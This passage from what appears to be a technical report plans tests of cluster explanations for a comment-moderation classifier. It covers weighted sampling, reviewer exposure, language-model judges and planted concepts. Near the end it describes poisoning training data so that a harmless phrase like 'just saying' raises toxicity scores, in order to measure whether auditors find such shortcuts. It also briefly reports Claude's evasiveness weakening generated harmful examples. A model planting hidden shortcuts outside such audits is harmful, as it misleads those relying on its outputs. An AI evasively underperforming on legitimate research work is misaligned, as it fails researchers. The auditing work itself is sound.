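| Estimated share of comments | | 11% | 18% | 71% | 57% | 22% |

The estimates weight each band by its share of all clusters or all comments. For example, the estimated share of clusters with a correct name is

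$$\frac{40 \times \frac{24}{40} + 160 \times \frac{32}{40} + 200 \times \frac{36}{40}}{400} = 0.83$$

with a margin of error of about 6 points. The unweighted result, 92 of 120 or 77%, would estimate neither the share of clusters nor the share of comments.

In this example, the platform could truthfully report that 83% of its clusters have correct names. But only 16% of the clusters have a correct name, are stable and affect the verdict, and these contain 22% of the comments. Most small clusters have correct names but do not reappear in other runs, so their names describe groups that depend partly on chance.

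The additional comments could also show that the explanations work worst for people whose comments were wrongly flagged, who have the best reason to appeal. This would be the case if, for example, the cluster names fit 85% of correctly flagged comments but only 50% of false alarms. With 100 comments in each of three groups, a difference between two groups would have to be about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance, so a platform concerned about smaller differences needs larger samples.

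### Exposure and language-model judges

Each of the three testers would spend about 49 hours reading abusive comments, or roughly 25 working days at two hours a day. They should know this before they agree to take part, and they should be able to skip comments or stop. The analyst has to report skipped comments, because the worst comments may be concentrated in a few clusters.

Softening the text is not an easy solution. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested a system that modifies hateful text to protect moderators, and found that the benefits moderators perceived did not match the actual effect on their mental well-being. Hiding words could also make the test invalid, since a tester may need to see exactly how a comment uses a slur.

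Language models could do much of the reading. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared people with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an intruder test for SAE features. The test is to find the one text in five that doesn't belong with the others, and it doesn't require naming the feature. People found the intruder 65% of the time, averaged across 56 features. Claude's scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores.

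On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. The human judges were the researchers themselves, and the texts were general rather than abusive. Even if a model ranks clusters in nearly the same order as people do, it could still accept too many comments in all the clusters that contain slurs.

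A platform therefore has to check the model on its own material. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed a statistical procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. The procedure needs only a modest number of human-annotated examples. In the plan above, a model could make all 14,400 judgements in the main name test while people repeated a random fifth of them, which would reduce the human work from 120 hours to 24.

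Automatic scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the name. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) drew five sets of examples for the same SAE feature and got nearly identical descriptions of algebraic equations. When a model used these descriptions to predict how strongly the feature would respond, the scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. When the model had the simpler task of deciding whether the feature was active, the score was 0.650 every time. Yes-or-no questions about cluster membership are therefore probably safer, and repeating the test with new comments would show how much the results vary.

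### Planted concepts

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a classifier uses, so even perfect human judgements would not provide ground truth. Known labels can replace part of that list. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) withheld some known concepts while training an image model, then matched each discovered cluster to the withheld concept it predicted best. A moderation team could withhold the "threat" labels in Civil Comments and check whether any cluster recovers them. With 400 clusters, one may match by chance, so the analyst should choose the match on the discovery data and score it on the test data. A good match shows that the classifier's vectors contain information about threats, but not that the classifier uses it.

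Another option is to create data with a known structure. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude generate 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one, compared with 5% by chance. On a similar set about 18 harmful topics, accuracy was 84%. They attribute the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which probably made the harmful examples both worse and harder to summarise. The experiment tested whether Clio can recover what texts are about, which is easier than recovering what a classifier responds to.

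Planting a concept in the classifier itself would be a more direct test. Kroeger and Bindschaedler did this with coloured patches on pictures of cats and dogs. For a moderation classifier, a developer could add a harmless phrase such as "just saying" to 30% of the toxic training comments, fine-tune a copy of the classifier, and confirm that adding the phrase to harmless comments raises their toxicity scores. Analysts who don't know about the phrase would then follow the full protocol and report any shortcuts they find.

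Finding one planted shortcut would prove little, because an analyst who expects a shortcut may report several and be right about one by chance. The developer could prepare ten copies of the classifier with different planted shortcuts and ten without any, and give them to analysts in random order. If the analysts found eight of the ten shortcuts and reported false ones in only one of the clean copies, the method would have a measured success rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Varying how often each planted phrase appears would show how rare a shortcut can be and still be visible in the clusters.

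These rates would apply only to shortcuts similar to the planted ones. A fixed phrase is easy to recognise once the comments containing it are in one cluster, but a tendency to mistake reclaimed slurs for abuse has no single wording and may be spread across many clusters. A developer could plant a less obvious shortcut, such as scoring politely worded threats lower, by relabelling those threats in the training data. But fine-tuning may add the shortcut in a simpler form than ordinary training would, so analysts could find the planted version and still miss one learned in ordinary training.
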